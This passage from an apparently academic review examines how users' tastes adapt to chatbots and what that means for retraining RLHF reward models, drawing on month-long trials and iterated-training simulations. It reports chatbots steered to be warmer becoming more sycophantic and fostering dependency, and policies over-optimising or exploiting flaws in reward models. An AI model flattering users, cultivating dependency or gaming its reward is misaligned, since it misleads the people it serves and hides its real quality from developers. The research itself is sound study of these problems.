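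If people prefer 0.5h + 10, habit has half as much influence. With retraining in every round, intensity rises in shrinking steps and settles at 20, the level people are then both used to and like best. The ratings followed the same pattern in the earlier example, where a fifth of the audience adjusted each time. Retraining every five or ten rounds leads to the same level more slowly. A frozen system would stay at 10 while the audience came to prefer 15, leaving a lasting loss of 25. In this case re-collection corrects the mismatch, though it also raises intensity by a limited amount.

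Early ratings are again a poor guide to whether intensity will settle. Measuring the influence of habit directly would be better, by keeping separate groups at different intensities for a while and then asking each group which intensity it likes best. If the intensities two groups are used to differ by 10 points and their favourites differ by 5, the habit coefficient is 0.5.

### When people tire of one style and recover

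People who are bored with a feature may want something different instead of more of the same. *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007) distinguishes these reactions by tracking habituation and satiation levels separately. The later *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation* describes a trade-off between seeking variety and keeping up acquired habits. Martindale (1986), in *Aesthetic Evolution*, argued that both kinds of change occur in the history of art. He held that novelty and complexity increase steadily because artists must keep overcoming their audience's boredom, while dreamlike content increases during a style and falls when a new style replaces it.

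Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give a formal account of fatigue and recovery. Each option has a satiation level that rises when people consume it and fades when they don't:

next satiation = γ × (satiation + 1 if shown, or + 0 if not)

rating = base rating − λ × satiation

In this example, two styles each have a base rating of 10, γ is 0.5 and λ is 4. The developer retrains every round and the KL penalty is weak, so the policy uses only the style that people currently rate higher. The policy starts with style A.

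| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of A | 10 | 8 | 9 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 7.4 |
| Rating of B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| Style used | A | B | A | B | A | B |

The policy cycles between the two styles forever, and the style in use settles at a rating of 8.67. Neither style becomes more extreme, and either would return to a rating of 10 after a long rest, so the cycling causes no lasting drift. A frozen reward model that kept the policy on style A would leave users with answers they rate at 6.

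Leqi and colleagues prove that when the options are identical, always choosing the one with the highest current rating means showing them in turn, and that no other order gives a higher total. *A Taste for Variety* (2024) also finds that periodic consumption is optimal when an action becomes less rewarding with repetition. These results assume that the system can switch as quickly as people tire. If the developer retrains only every fifth round, each style stays in use for five rounds and the average rating falls to 7.5. If the developer retrains every tenth round, it falls to 6.8. A policy that mixed the styles at random in equal shares would score 8 without any retraining. A user can see the same phrase several times in a day, but collecting ratings and retraining takes weeks. When people tire this quickly, variety within one policy would serve them better than switching between successive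 policies.

Retraining on current ratings can also miss a better sequence when the styles differ in quality. Suppose style B has a base rating of 5. Style A's rating never falls below 6, however tired of it people become, so every refreshed reward model ranks A first and users get it every time. Showing B in every third round would raise the average rating to 6.62, because the break makes A more enjoyable when it returns. Leqi and colleagues give a similar example in which resting the favourite increases the total reward. Current ratings measure how people feel now, so they do not include the later benefit of a break.

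### Surprise and return to a baseline

Ratings can swing even when the system keeps showing the same thing. Curmei and colleagues simulated operant conditioning, in which people move towards things that turn out better than expected and away from things that turn out worse. A person's expectation is an average of their past ratings, weighted towards recent ones, and surprise is the current rating minus that expectation. (The printed formula reverses the subtraction, but the paper's explanation requires this order.) At first the item exceeds expectations and the person likes it more. Expectations then rise, a slightly disappointing experience makes the surprise negative, and liking collapses until the person has almost no preference left. Expectations then fall too, and another item can exceed them. The researchers found no evidence of such swings in the psychological studies they reviewed,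 and said that the prediction needed testing on a deployed system.

Their equation for hedonic adaptation, the tendency of satisfaction to return to its usual level, has tastes drift back to a fixed baseline whatever the system shows:

new taste = old taste + g × (baseline − old taste)

If this were the only effect, re-collecting data would correct little. A reward model trained on people at their baseline would become accurate again by itself. One trained on their first excited reactions would need a single refresh once the excitement had passed. When Curmei and colleagues combined this equation with the others, the pull of the baseline limited how far mere exposure moved people and confined the swings to the direction of the baseline taste.

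### Measurements that would tell the outcomes apart

Ratings of a system's current outputs can look good in all three cases. Under lock-in, people like what they get because they have grown used to it. With frequent retraining, escalation produces no loss, and cycling gives a steady 8.67. High variety can be misleading too. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that showed only items in the direction the user's estimated taste had just moved. It did worse than a standard method when tastes were fixed, but achieved higher ratings and more variety when tastes followed exposure, because it kept leading users from one taste to the next.

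A developer would learn more from stored outputs that cover several styles and several strengths of each. If users have tired of an old output, its lower rating fits both escalation and cycling. To separate them, the developer has to offer a stronger version and a different style together, and see which one users now prefer. The models make these predictions:

| Measurement | Lock-in | Escalation | Cycling |
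|---|---|---|---|
| What users like best, compared with newcomers | What they have seen most | A stronger version of what they have seen | The style they have seen least lately |
| Rating of an old output after weeks of something else | Falls | Falls if the replacement was stronger, rises if it was weaker | Recovers |
| Two groups that started with different outputs | Each keeps its own favourite | Both groups want ever more | Both groups alternate between the same styles |
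| Effect of retraining more often | Faster convergence | Faster rise | Shorter turns and higher ratings |

Comparing two groups is the best check for lock-in because it shows whether the starting point determined the winner. Each group needs its own system, retrained only on that group's reactions. If both groups' ratings went into one reward model, the larger group's early outputs could decide the result for everyone.

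The timing of the surveys matters most for cycling. In the table of alternating styles, a developer who collected ratings only in rounds 2, 4 and 6 would find B ahead every time and conclude that people consistently preferred it. Surveys at irregular intervals would reveal the alternation. For escalation, the repeated-rating test must include a new group of newcomers at every survey. If the newcomers' favourite level stays at 10 while that of long-term users climbs, exposure to the system probably caused the climb.

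## Experiments that follow people for weeks

Equations can show what happens if people tire of a style or grow fond of it, but not whether chatbot users do either, or how quickly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by having about 2,000 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks and rate it after each conversation. The researchers varied how much the chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, confides in the user and takes a personal interest in them, while a relationship-avoiding one is formal and cold.

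### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

Every participant used the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B. To change its manner, the researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activations while it processed text. Adding the whole vector (strength +1) gave the warmest version and subtracting it (−1) gave the coldest. They also used strengths of +0.5, 0 and −0.5. Written instructions would have been simpler, but participants could have overridden them by asking for a different manner. When simulated users did this halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

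Of the 2,028 people who entered the trial, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the last session. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, to conversations about personal matters or British policy, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations. After each conversation, which took 5 to 10 minutes, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session with a chatbot, and most answered another survey about a month later. Drop-out did not differ between the versions. Participants earned an hourly wage, which gave those who were bored a reason to continue that ordinary users don't have.

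After the first conversation, participants rated the two relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the two relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, which looks like habituation, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19, which looks like mere exposure. Over 19 sessions, that is a loss of 3.2 points and a gain of 3.6, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from higher ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions.

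The total narrowing is more certain than how much of it came from each manner. Anything that moved everyone's ratings during the month, such as boredom with the daily survey, is part of both trends. If boredom lowered every version's ratings by 0.1 points a session, then the change due to manner was a loss of 0.07 for the warm version and a gain of 0.29 for the cold one. The difference between the two trends would still be 0.36, and the researchers can attribute it to the chatbot's manner because they assigned the versions at random. The repeated-rating test could separate these shared influences from the effect of manner, but it uses stored outputs, and here people rated a new conversation each day. They chose each topic from a list of 25 and may have started with the ones that interested them most.

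Participants rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, 0.2 points apart on average, and this difference did not change significantly over the month. They seem to have adapted to the chatbot's manner without changing their minds about its usefulness. This supports Coyne's advice, described earlier, to collect judgments of tone and content separately.

Helpfulness ratings did vary with the topic, however. Relative to policy debates, conversations about personal matters lost 0.28 points of helpfulness per session. They started out 2.7 points more engaging than policy debates but lost about 0.22 points per session relative to them. If that decline were linear, they would be about 1.5 points less engaging by the twentieth session, although Kirk and colleagues do not report a test of the difference at that point. If the difference is real, ranking the two kinds of conversation by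 first impressions gave the wrong order. Habituation need not be the cause, since a chatbot may run out of new things to say about one person's life.

### The error in a frozen reward model

A reward model trained on the engagingness ratings from the first session and then left unchanged would, a month later, still predict an 11-point lead for the warm style, when the true lead was 4 points. On these averages, it would still rank the two styles correctly.

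Under the assumptions of the earlier example of styles A and B, with β at 10 points, the frozen reward model leads to a policy that gives warm answers 75 per cent of the time, while the later ratings would lead to 60 per cent. With β at 1 point, at least 98 per cent of answers are warm in both cases.

The warm style was also more sycophantic, meaning it more often told users what they wanted to hear, and the ratings did not account for this. When Kirk and colleagues ran the steered models on standard tests, sycophancy rose from 37 per cent at strength −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5. A developer who subtracted 6 points from the warm style's ratings for that increase would choose the warm style based on the first session and the cold style based on the last.

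Kirk and colleagues similarly conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. However, the 7-point error applies only to engagingness. Raters who compare whole answers also consider helpfulness, where the gap between the styles hardly changed, so the error in an overall score would probably be smaller.

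### The strongest version

Averaged over the month, people found the version with half-strength warmth (+0.5) the most engaging and rated the full-strength version lower. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that almost-human robots can cause. They had checked beforehand that steering did not make the answers noticeably less coherent.

How reactions to the strongest version changed over time is less clear. The statistical model lets the average rating vary with strength along a curve, but it assumes that the change in rating per session varies with strength along a straight line. The published trends imply a loss of about 0.11 points a session at half strength and 0.23 at full strength. The researchers did not estimate a separate trend for the full-strength version, so the second figure depends on the straight-line assumption. People might have tired of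 that version faster than this, or they might have got used to its excesses and begun to like it more.

Kirk and colleagues kept five groups of about 400 people at different strengths for a month, which was the first half of the experiment proposed earlier to measure the influence of habit. But the participants did not try the other strengths at the end, so the trial cannot show whether preferences escalate, such as whether a month at half strength makes people want full strength.

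Chatbots have been getting warmer. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and found that scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a steering strength of 0.27. Many things could have caused the rise, including developers copying one another, so it is weak evidence of escalation. It does suggest that participants who already used chatbots were accustomed to a fairly warm manner before the trial, so their first ratings may have understated how much a newcomer to chatbots would enjoy it.

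### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but they can diverge, most severely in addiction. Kirk and colleagues measured liking with the daily ratings of likeability and engagingness. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which they assessed each week by asking how much people agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

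Users of the warm versions reported 6 points more distress about being without the chatbot than users of the cold ones. Distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones, even as people found those versions less engaging. But most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. In earlier weeks, they had been asked about a weekend without it. The measurements therefore mix growing attachment with a change in what people were losing.

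Two other measures avoid this problem. After the month, people who had used a warm version rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used a cold one. In the single-session trial, the difference a month later was small and not statistically significant. The researchers also told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either end the study at once or stay to say goodbye for no extra pay. In the month-long trial, 44 per cent stayed, and the odds of staying were twice as high as after a single session. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not assign people at random to the two trials. The warm versions as a group also did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

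Kirk and colleagues then estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each person.

| Share of participants | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Across all versions, 59 per cent of people came to like their chatbot more over the month. An average trend can be close to zero even when large groups are moving in opposite directions, and a single reward model, whether frozen or refreshed, would fit neither group well.

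The researchers regard the 23 per cent who liked the chatbot less but wanted it more as showing signs of dependency. They estimate that one more person fell into this group for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had personal conversations with a warm version instead of policy debates with a cold one. These categories are rough because a tiny decline in liking counts the same as a steep one, and each person's trend in wanting is based on at most four weekly answers, the last of them affected by the end of the trial.

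Other studies do not show that wanting always grows. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games, and asked them four weeks after the study whether they had continued. Of the 65 people in each group who answered, 14 were still using the chatbot and 40 were still playing the games, so by their own account the chatbot was less habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey with 439 people at follow-up, found that those who used chatbots more intensively at the start also used them more for companionship later. Because the survey did not assign anyone to a chatbot, this could reflect lasting differences between people as easily as a growing attachment.

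The distinction affects what retraining would do. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, fresh ratings of engagingness would have reduced the reward for warmth, while fresh data on whether people wanted to come back might have increased it. The warm versions also gave users no measurable benefit in emotional or social health over the month, so a stronger wish to come back was not a sign that the chatbot was doing them more good.

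### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

Warmth and sycophancy rose together in those steered models. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (May 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues varied agreement while giving each chatbot the same instructions on tone and format. One of the paper's five studies followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot.

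People with a chatbot had 12 conversations, four a week, about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots, all based on GPT-4o, kept no memory of earlier conversations. After each session, people rated how well the chatbot had understood them and how helpful it had been, and reported how they felt, how certain they were of their own view and whether they meant to act on the advice. About 84 per cent completed every session.

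The sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one on feeling understood, helpfulness and mood throughout the study. Ratings of feeling understood rose slightly over time for both chatbots, more steeply for the sycophantic one, while the other session ratings stayed flat or declined a little. A reward model trained on the first session's ratings of feeling understood would thus have slightly understated the sycophantic chatbot's later advantage, the opposite of the error for engagingness in the month-long trial.

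Kirk and colleagues found that perceived understanding declined over their month-long trial. The two trials used different language models, topics and questions, so it is hard to tell why they disagree. Kirk and colleagues also saw the clearest habituation in ratings of whether the chatbot was boring or engaging, which Ibrahim and colleagues did not ask about in their session ratings. Over 12 sessions, habituation at the rate Kirk and colleagues found would narrow the gap by 4 points on a 100-point scale. That is about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, which would be easy to mistake for no change.

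The sycophantic chatbot also changed how people judged others. On seven-point scales, its users rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot, although they spent just as much time with other people. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but this difference was only 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being understood without effort raises the standard by which people judge their relationships.

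If so, it might also raise the standard for the next chatbot. Suppose a developer replaced the sycophantic version with a neutral one and then collected ratings. Existing users might rate the new version lower for not meeting an expectation the old one had created. Retraining on those ratings would push the policy back towards agreement and lock in the early sycophancy. The study did not switch anyone from one chatbot to another, so this is a conjecture.

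In another of the five studies, 500 people had a brief conversation with each of the three chatbots and chose the one they would most like to go on talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Reward models learn from choices similar to this one. Offering the same choice to the people who had spent three weeks with one of the chatbots would have shown whether the preference lasts.

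### Telling a changed mind from an inconsistent answer

With hundreds of people in each group, random inconsistency mostly cancels out of the averages, but it does not cancel out for one person. Suppose someone's underlying view never changes, but they pick the answer that matches it only 90 per cent of the time, at random. Asked twice, they will give two different answers 18 per cent of the time. A developer who compared the two surveys might think that the person's taste had drifted and retrain on noise.

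*Moral Change or Noise?*, published in November 2025, measured how often this kind of reversal happens. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain from a transplant, time on the waiting list, number of dependants and criminal record. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions, including 132 who completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart, so five took just over a week.

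On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. People who weighed more features changed their answers more often.

To separate real change from inconsistency, the researchers measured two kinds of stability. The first was how consistently a person answered the repeated pairs. For the second, they fitted a simple statistical model to the person's answers in each session and checked how often models from different sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs, after allowing for chance. They then split each measure at its median. The 55 people whose answers wavered while their fitted models stayed stable were probably applying a steady rule unreliably. The 49 whose models shifted while their repeated answers held steady were more likely to be changing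 the rule. Another 147 were stable on both measures, and 153 were unstable on both.

The method cannot fully separate inconsistent answers from real change. Each fitted model estimates the weights of eight features from only 60 answers, so randomness in the answers alone will make models from different sessions disagree. The two kinds of stability were strongly correlated, at 0.65. Agreement between sessions fell as the time between them grew, which suggests some real drift, but that correlation was only −0.12. It would help to compare pairs repeated within a session with pairs repeated across sessions, but the paper's stability score combines the two. Repeats within a session were minutes apart, so disagreement between them mostly measures inconsistency, and any extra disagreement across sessions would point to change.

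People with stable answers relied steadily more on their most important feature. They might have been working out what they really thought, in which case a system should follow their later answers. Or they might have grown tired and started taking a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide. The researchers conclude that it is impossible to tell which explanation is right from people's choices alone, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

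They also trained a small neural network on each person's answers from one session and tested it on later sessions. For models trained on the first session, the fitted error rate began at about 14 per cent for people who were stable on both measures and 24 per cent for people who were unstable on both. It then rose with the logarithm of the number of comparisons since training. If the logarithm is natural, each tenfold increase in comparisons added about 1.4 percentage points for the stable group and 2.8 for the unstable group. In the unstable group, the rise was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions.

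The growth in error was therefore much smaller than the 10-point difference between the groups at the start. Fresh answers could remove the error that comes from drift, but they would be just as inconsistent as the old ones. A developer with a limited budget might gain more by asking inconsistent people the same question several times.

Participants judged imaginary patients and saw no system's outputs, so any real change came from the passage of time or from the judging itself, not from audience adaptation. The study is more relevant to raters, and to Lambert, Gilbert and Zick's question of whether labelling many examples in a row shifts a person's preferences. The participants' growing reliance on one feature suggests that it might.

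### What the trials leave untested

No trial retrained the system on the later ratings. Kirk et al. and Ibrahim et al. kept each chatbot's manner fixed while people's reactions changed, which measures the mismatch that would arise with a frozen reward model. They could not observe how people would react to a policy trained on those changed reactions, so their results do not show whether retraining would settle down, escalate or cycle.

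Four weeks may also be too short. If the trends in engagingness continued in a straight line, the warm style's remaining 4-point lead would disappear after another 11 sessions, a little over two working weeks, and a frozen reward model would then rank the styles wrongly. But adaptation often slows as people approach a new resting point, so the gap might instead have settled at 3 points. Total exposure was also small, since twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes add up to 100 to 200 minutes, which a heavy user of a companion chatbot could exceed in a day.

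The trials also did not test recovery, which the cycling model depends on, because each person kept the same style throughout. The month-long trial might still provide some evidence, since its participants had no conversations at weekends. If their boredom faded with rest, they should have rated the warm versions higher on Mondays than on the Fridays before. Kirk and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check this without a new experiment.

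Testing the effect of re-collecting ratings would require a longer trial. Steering makes this fairly easy, because the researchers could imitate retraining by moving people to whichever strength they had most recently rated highest. One group would keep the strength it rated highest at the start. A second group would sample all five strengths at the end of each month and spend the next month with the one it rated highest. New recruits would rate the same five strengths each time. If the second group's choice kept rising while the recruits' favourite stayed the same, retraining would be causing escalation. If the second group's choice changed once and then stayed the same, and that group gave higher ratings than the first, retraining would have corrected the mismatch.

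## Simulations of repeated reward-model training

Unlike the trials, which followed real people but never retrained the chatbot, simulations retrain the reward model and the policy many times and use a program in place of people. The researcher decides whether the program's preferences change, so a simulation that keeps them fixed shows how much retraining improves a system when no audience has adapted to it.

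### A judge that never changes

In the usual set-up, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in 2023, a large "gold" reward model replaces the human raters. It labels the better answer in each pair, and a much smaller reward model trains on these labels. The policy trains only on the small model's scores, but researchers can check any answer's gold score and so see when over-optimisation begins.

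In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran this set-up for four rounds. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the small reward model 70 million and the policy 410 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose one answer from each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. They set the weight of the KL penalty, β, to 0.0001, so the penalty hardly restrained the policy.

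After one round, over-optimisation was severe, and the policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL distance from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at that distance.

The researchers tested three ways of combining old and new comparisons. They trained the reward model on only the newest 1,000, on all the comparisons so far, or on an equal sample from each round, with the total held constant. Using all of them worked best, especially at KL distances of 50 to 200, and the other two methods gave results similar to each other. The newest-only reward model had no more data in round four than in round one, so its improvement must have come from training on answers more like those a trained policy produces. Keeping all the comparisons added the benefit of a larger dataset.

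That second benefit depends on old comparisons staying valid. Suppose an audience tires of style A, and the share who prefer it to style B falls from 70 per cent to 60, 50 and then 40 over four rounds. A model trained equally on all four rounds would see A preferred in 55 per cent of comparisons, although 60 per cent of people now prefer B. The gold model's preferences do not change, so the simulation could not reveal this problem.

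The researchers also tried combining the reward models themselves, by averaging their scores, averaging their parameters or using the lowest score any of them gave. With the 70-million-parameter models, none of these clearly beat using the latest model alone. By the fourth round with the 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or using the lowest came close to the results of pooling the data.

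Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most reliable choice. When each round instead continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. With the same method of sampling comparisons, policies that restarted improved in every round. Starting partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting the policy would not undo habits that real users had formed with earlier policies.

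Gains levelled off after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained. The judge's preferences never changed in this simulation, so a developer who sees large gains for two or three rounds and then little change could be wrong to think that the audience adapted and then settled.

### Failures without any change in taste

Retraining a reward model on fresh labels does not always help, even when the judge's preferences stay the same. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a loop in which the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Those outputs then make up the next training set, and retraining on them can reinforce the error. The paper reports a small simulation in which a reward model was retrained 4,000 times on the 50 most recent outputs. The policy first approached the output that the judge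 liked best, then drifted away from it. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the judge's preferences.

Their remedy lowers the score of outputs that the reward model overrates. Since developers do not know the true scores, one version treats a fall in an output's score between the last two reward models as a sign that the score was too high. They tested the remedy on a language model with a billion parameters, using another language model as the judge. Over 817 questions, the version with access to the judge's preferences won 63 per cent of decided comparisons against ordinary retraining. The version that used score changes won 55 per cent, with 374 ties. The test shows that ordinary retraining can be improved on, but it does not show that retraining was worse than leaving the reward model alone, because it did not include a frozen reward model.

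An adapting audience would complicate this remedy, because scores would also change when people's tastes changed. The second version would then favour any style whose score was rising. If the score was rising because people were getting used to the style, the remedy would speed up lock-in.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated training can also cycle when preferences stay constant. It studies a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons. The policy maximises its average chance of beating a sampled answer, minus a KL penalty, and the samples can come from the previous policy. The cycling arises when preferences are circular, which can happen in a group even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three styles A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer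 A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

Under their formula, if the reference model uses the styles equally, β is 0.05, and the first policy uses A in 80 per cent of its answers and B and C in 10 per cent each, then the second policy uses C in 90 per cent of its answers, the third uses B in 92 per cent, and the fourth uses A in 92 per cent. With β at 0.2, the shares settle at a third each. The users' rankings stay the same throughout, so a repeated-rating test on stored answers would show no change. If users were tiring of each style and recovering, their ratings of the stored answers would rise and fall.

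Chen and colleagues find that when everyone's preferences follow one clear order, aggressive training on the policy's own answers can concentrate the policy on a few of those answers. This is similar to what happens in Ferbach and colleagues' model with fixed preferences.

### Adjusting old comparisons without new labels

If part of the problem is that raters judged the wrong answers, a developer can sometimes fix it without asking them again. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but give each pair a weight:

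weight = current policy's probability of writing both answers / original policy's probability of writing both answers

If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 6. If it is half as likely to write each, the weight is 0.25. The retrained reward model therefore fits best on the answers the current policy tends to write.

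The full formula also includes the probability that a rater picks the winning answer now, divided by the probability at the time of the original comparison. The method assumes these are equal, so they cancel. Suppose 69 per cent of people preferred style A to style B at first and 40 per cent do now. Comparisons that A won should then have an extra factor of 0.40/0.69, or 0.58, and comparisons that B won a factor of 0.60/0.31, or 1.94. The method uses 1 for both. The old labels contain no information about current preferences, so no reweighting based on the policy's probabilities can detect the change.

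The researchers tested the method on two tasks, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model and no new human judgments. On a summarising task, a one-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9 per cent of the time after standard training and 73.6 per cent with the full method, averaged over three runs. On a chatbot task, the win rate rose from 21.3 to 24.5 per cent.

Much of the gain may have come from something other than the weights. The method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs on the summarising task, the researchers made this change but kept the reward model frozen:

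| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Frozen reward model, KL penalty measured from a later policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The weights were also mild, because the researchers raised each one to the power of 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. This turns a weight of 6 into 1.002, and even a pair that the current policy is 10⁴³ times less likely to write keeps about 90 per cent of its weight. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the whole procedure than to the correction alone. Moving the KL penalty's reference point also carries a risk that experiments with a constant judge cannot reveal. In the earlier escalation example, the penalty stopped intensity from rising without limit only while the reference stayed fixed.

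Other methods for getting more use out of old judgments also cannot detect changes in what users want. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model on English comparisons together with unlabelled text in Korean, Thai or Chinese. This raised its average accuracy in the other languages from 62.1 to 66.1 per cent. The method works to the extent that speakers of both languages want the same things. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates the reward model during training using the policy's internal activations, to keep the policy from exploiting a fixed pattern such as high scores for apologies. The activations can show changes in the policy but not in its users' preferences.

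### Giving recent comparisons more weight

Other simulations let the preferences change. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted direct preference optimisation so that older comparisons count for less:

weight = γ^age

Age is the number of time steps between a comparison and the newest one, and γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps. The same weights could be used to train a separate reward model.

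Suppose preferences change abruptly at step 81 of 100. Only a fifth of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, and ordinary training treats them as noise. With γ at 0.95, the comparisons made after the change carry about 65 per cent of the total weight.

The experiments created drift in three ways and trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the resulting data. First, the labels on survey answers from different countries moved gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Second, one reward model labelled pairs of answers up to a chosen step, and another labelled them afterwards. Third, a score for safety replaced a score for helpfulness, either suddenly or gradually. The experiments then measured how often the trained model ranked new pairs in line with the latest preferences.

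On the survey data, time-weighting raised accuracy from about 55 per cent to over 60 per cent. In the gradual shift from helpfulness to safety, it raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The gains were largest, up to 20 points, when most labels had changed recently. When preferences had not changed, time-weighting matched ordinary training. In a smaller test, discarding all data outside a recent window reached similar accuracy but needed more training.

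Choosing γ is harder in practice than in these experiments. For the sudden shifts from helpfulness to safety, the researchers set γ using a formula that includes the date of the change, which a developer would not know. Their theory also requires a known limit on the total drift. Even then, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Without drift, the bound typically shrinks with the square root, and halving it takes four times as much.

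In all three experiments, the researchers fixed the schedule of labels before training, so the policy's answers had no effect on the drift. They present the method as a response to outside influences such as new information, demographic change and cultural trends. The experiments therefore show that time-weighting can track drift that is independent of the policy, but they do not show what happens when a policy trained to follow the drift causes more of it.

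Later simulations also set the change in preferences in advance. *PEARL* (2026) reverses the preferences of 75 per cent of its simulated users over three rounds, so that their least favourite options become their favourites, and then keeps them fixed for seven. Every method performed worse during the first three rounds. The method that kept trying different options finished 3.6 points ahead of one that always chose the apparent best. The paper excludes endless drift as unrealistic, so its simulation cannot produce endless escalation.

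*PREFER* (2026) studies a system that writes personalised summaries of reviews. In one simulation, the user's interest moved steadily from one aspect of the reviews to another. The system tracked the shift with a delay, and did so better when its choice of evidence included some randomness. In another test, the user's preferences stayed the same. The updated system scored 0.398 on the paper's measure of how well the evidence suited the user, while a version that never updated scored 0.101. Updating helped even without drift because the system was still learning the user's fixed preferences.

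### Time-weighting when the policy causes the drift

The earlier escalation example shows the effect recent data can have when the policy changes people's tastes. In that example, people always want 10 points more of a feature than they are used to. Suppose the developer retrains every round and sets the feature to the weighted average of people's favourite levels so far.

| Data used | Long-run rise in intensity per round | Long-run gap between people's favourite level and the level shown |
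|---|---|---|
| Newest round only | 2 | 0 |
| γ = 0.8 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| γ = 0.95 | 0.4 | 7.9 |
| All rounds equally | falls towards 0 | rises towards 10 |
| First round only (frozen) | 0 | rises towards 10 |

Discounting old data more steeply closes the gap but makes the feature escalate faster. If all rounds count equally, intensity reaches about 30 after 50 rounds, compared with 110 if only the newest counts. Time-weighting therefore lets a developer choose among compromises between a frozen reward model and a fully refreshed one. In the simulations with scripted drift, a steeper discount could reduce accuracy by wasting data, but it could not make preferences change faster.

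### Separating adaptation from ordinary improvement

A policy can therefore improve after re-collection for several reasons unrelated to adaptation. The new comparisons cover the answers the policy now writes, they enlarge the dataset, and retraining often involves changes to the policy's starting point or its KL penalty. Poor predictions on new data are also ambiguous. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in production, reports that its reward models predicted later batches of comparisons only slightly better than chance, which could happen whether or not users' tastes had changed.

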